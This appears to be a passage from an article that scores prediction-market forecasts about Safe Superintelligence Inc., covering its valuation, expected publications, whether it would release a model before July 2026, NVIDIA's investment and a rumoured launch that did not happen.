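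Traders underestimated SSI's valuation. When the founder answer was at 59%, they gave the company a 44% chance of being valued at $10 billion or more, and its valuation reached $32 billion in April 2025. They also overestimated how much it would publish. They put 51% on SSI publishing work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of a neural network, and 48% on it announcing a score of at least 50 on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. SSI published neither, and mr_mino had promised to resolve NO wherever evidence was missing. Traders may not have thought much about some of these prices, since an answer that few people trade can stay near 50%.

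Manifold's *SSI/Ilya ship an AI before July 2026?* was much easier to satisfy, since any AI model would count, even one that only played chess. About four months before the deadline, an account that appears to be a bot bought NO at 22%, reasoning that SSI had shown nothing in almost two years and had only about twenty people. The price later fell to 10%. SSI had still released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), so the answer was NO. The 10% price scores 0.01, and the account's 22% entry price scores 0.05.

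SSI has plenty of money to continue like this. It has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, and Sutskever has been chief executive since Gross left. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and supplying it with new systems that would increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives the reported amount as $5 billion.

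A month later, a rumour spread that SSI's first model was imminent. It came from the investor Gavin Baker, who had said so on a podcast, and Globes reported it in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). No launch followed. In August, FutureSearch, which publishes its own forecasts, had put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 at 38%. It cut that to 8% after the rumour failed, and to 5% by mid-November.
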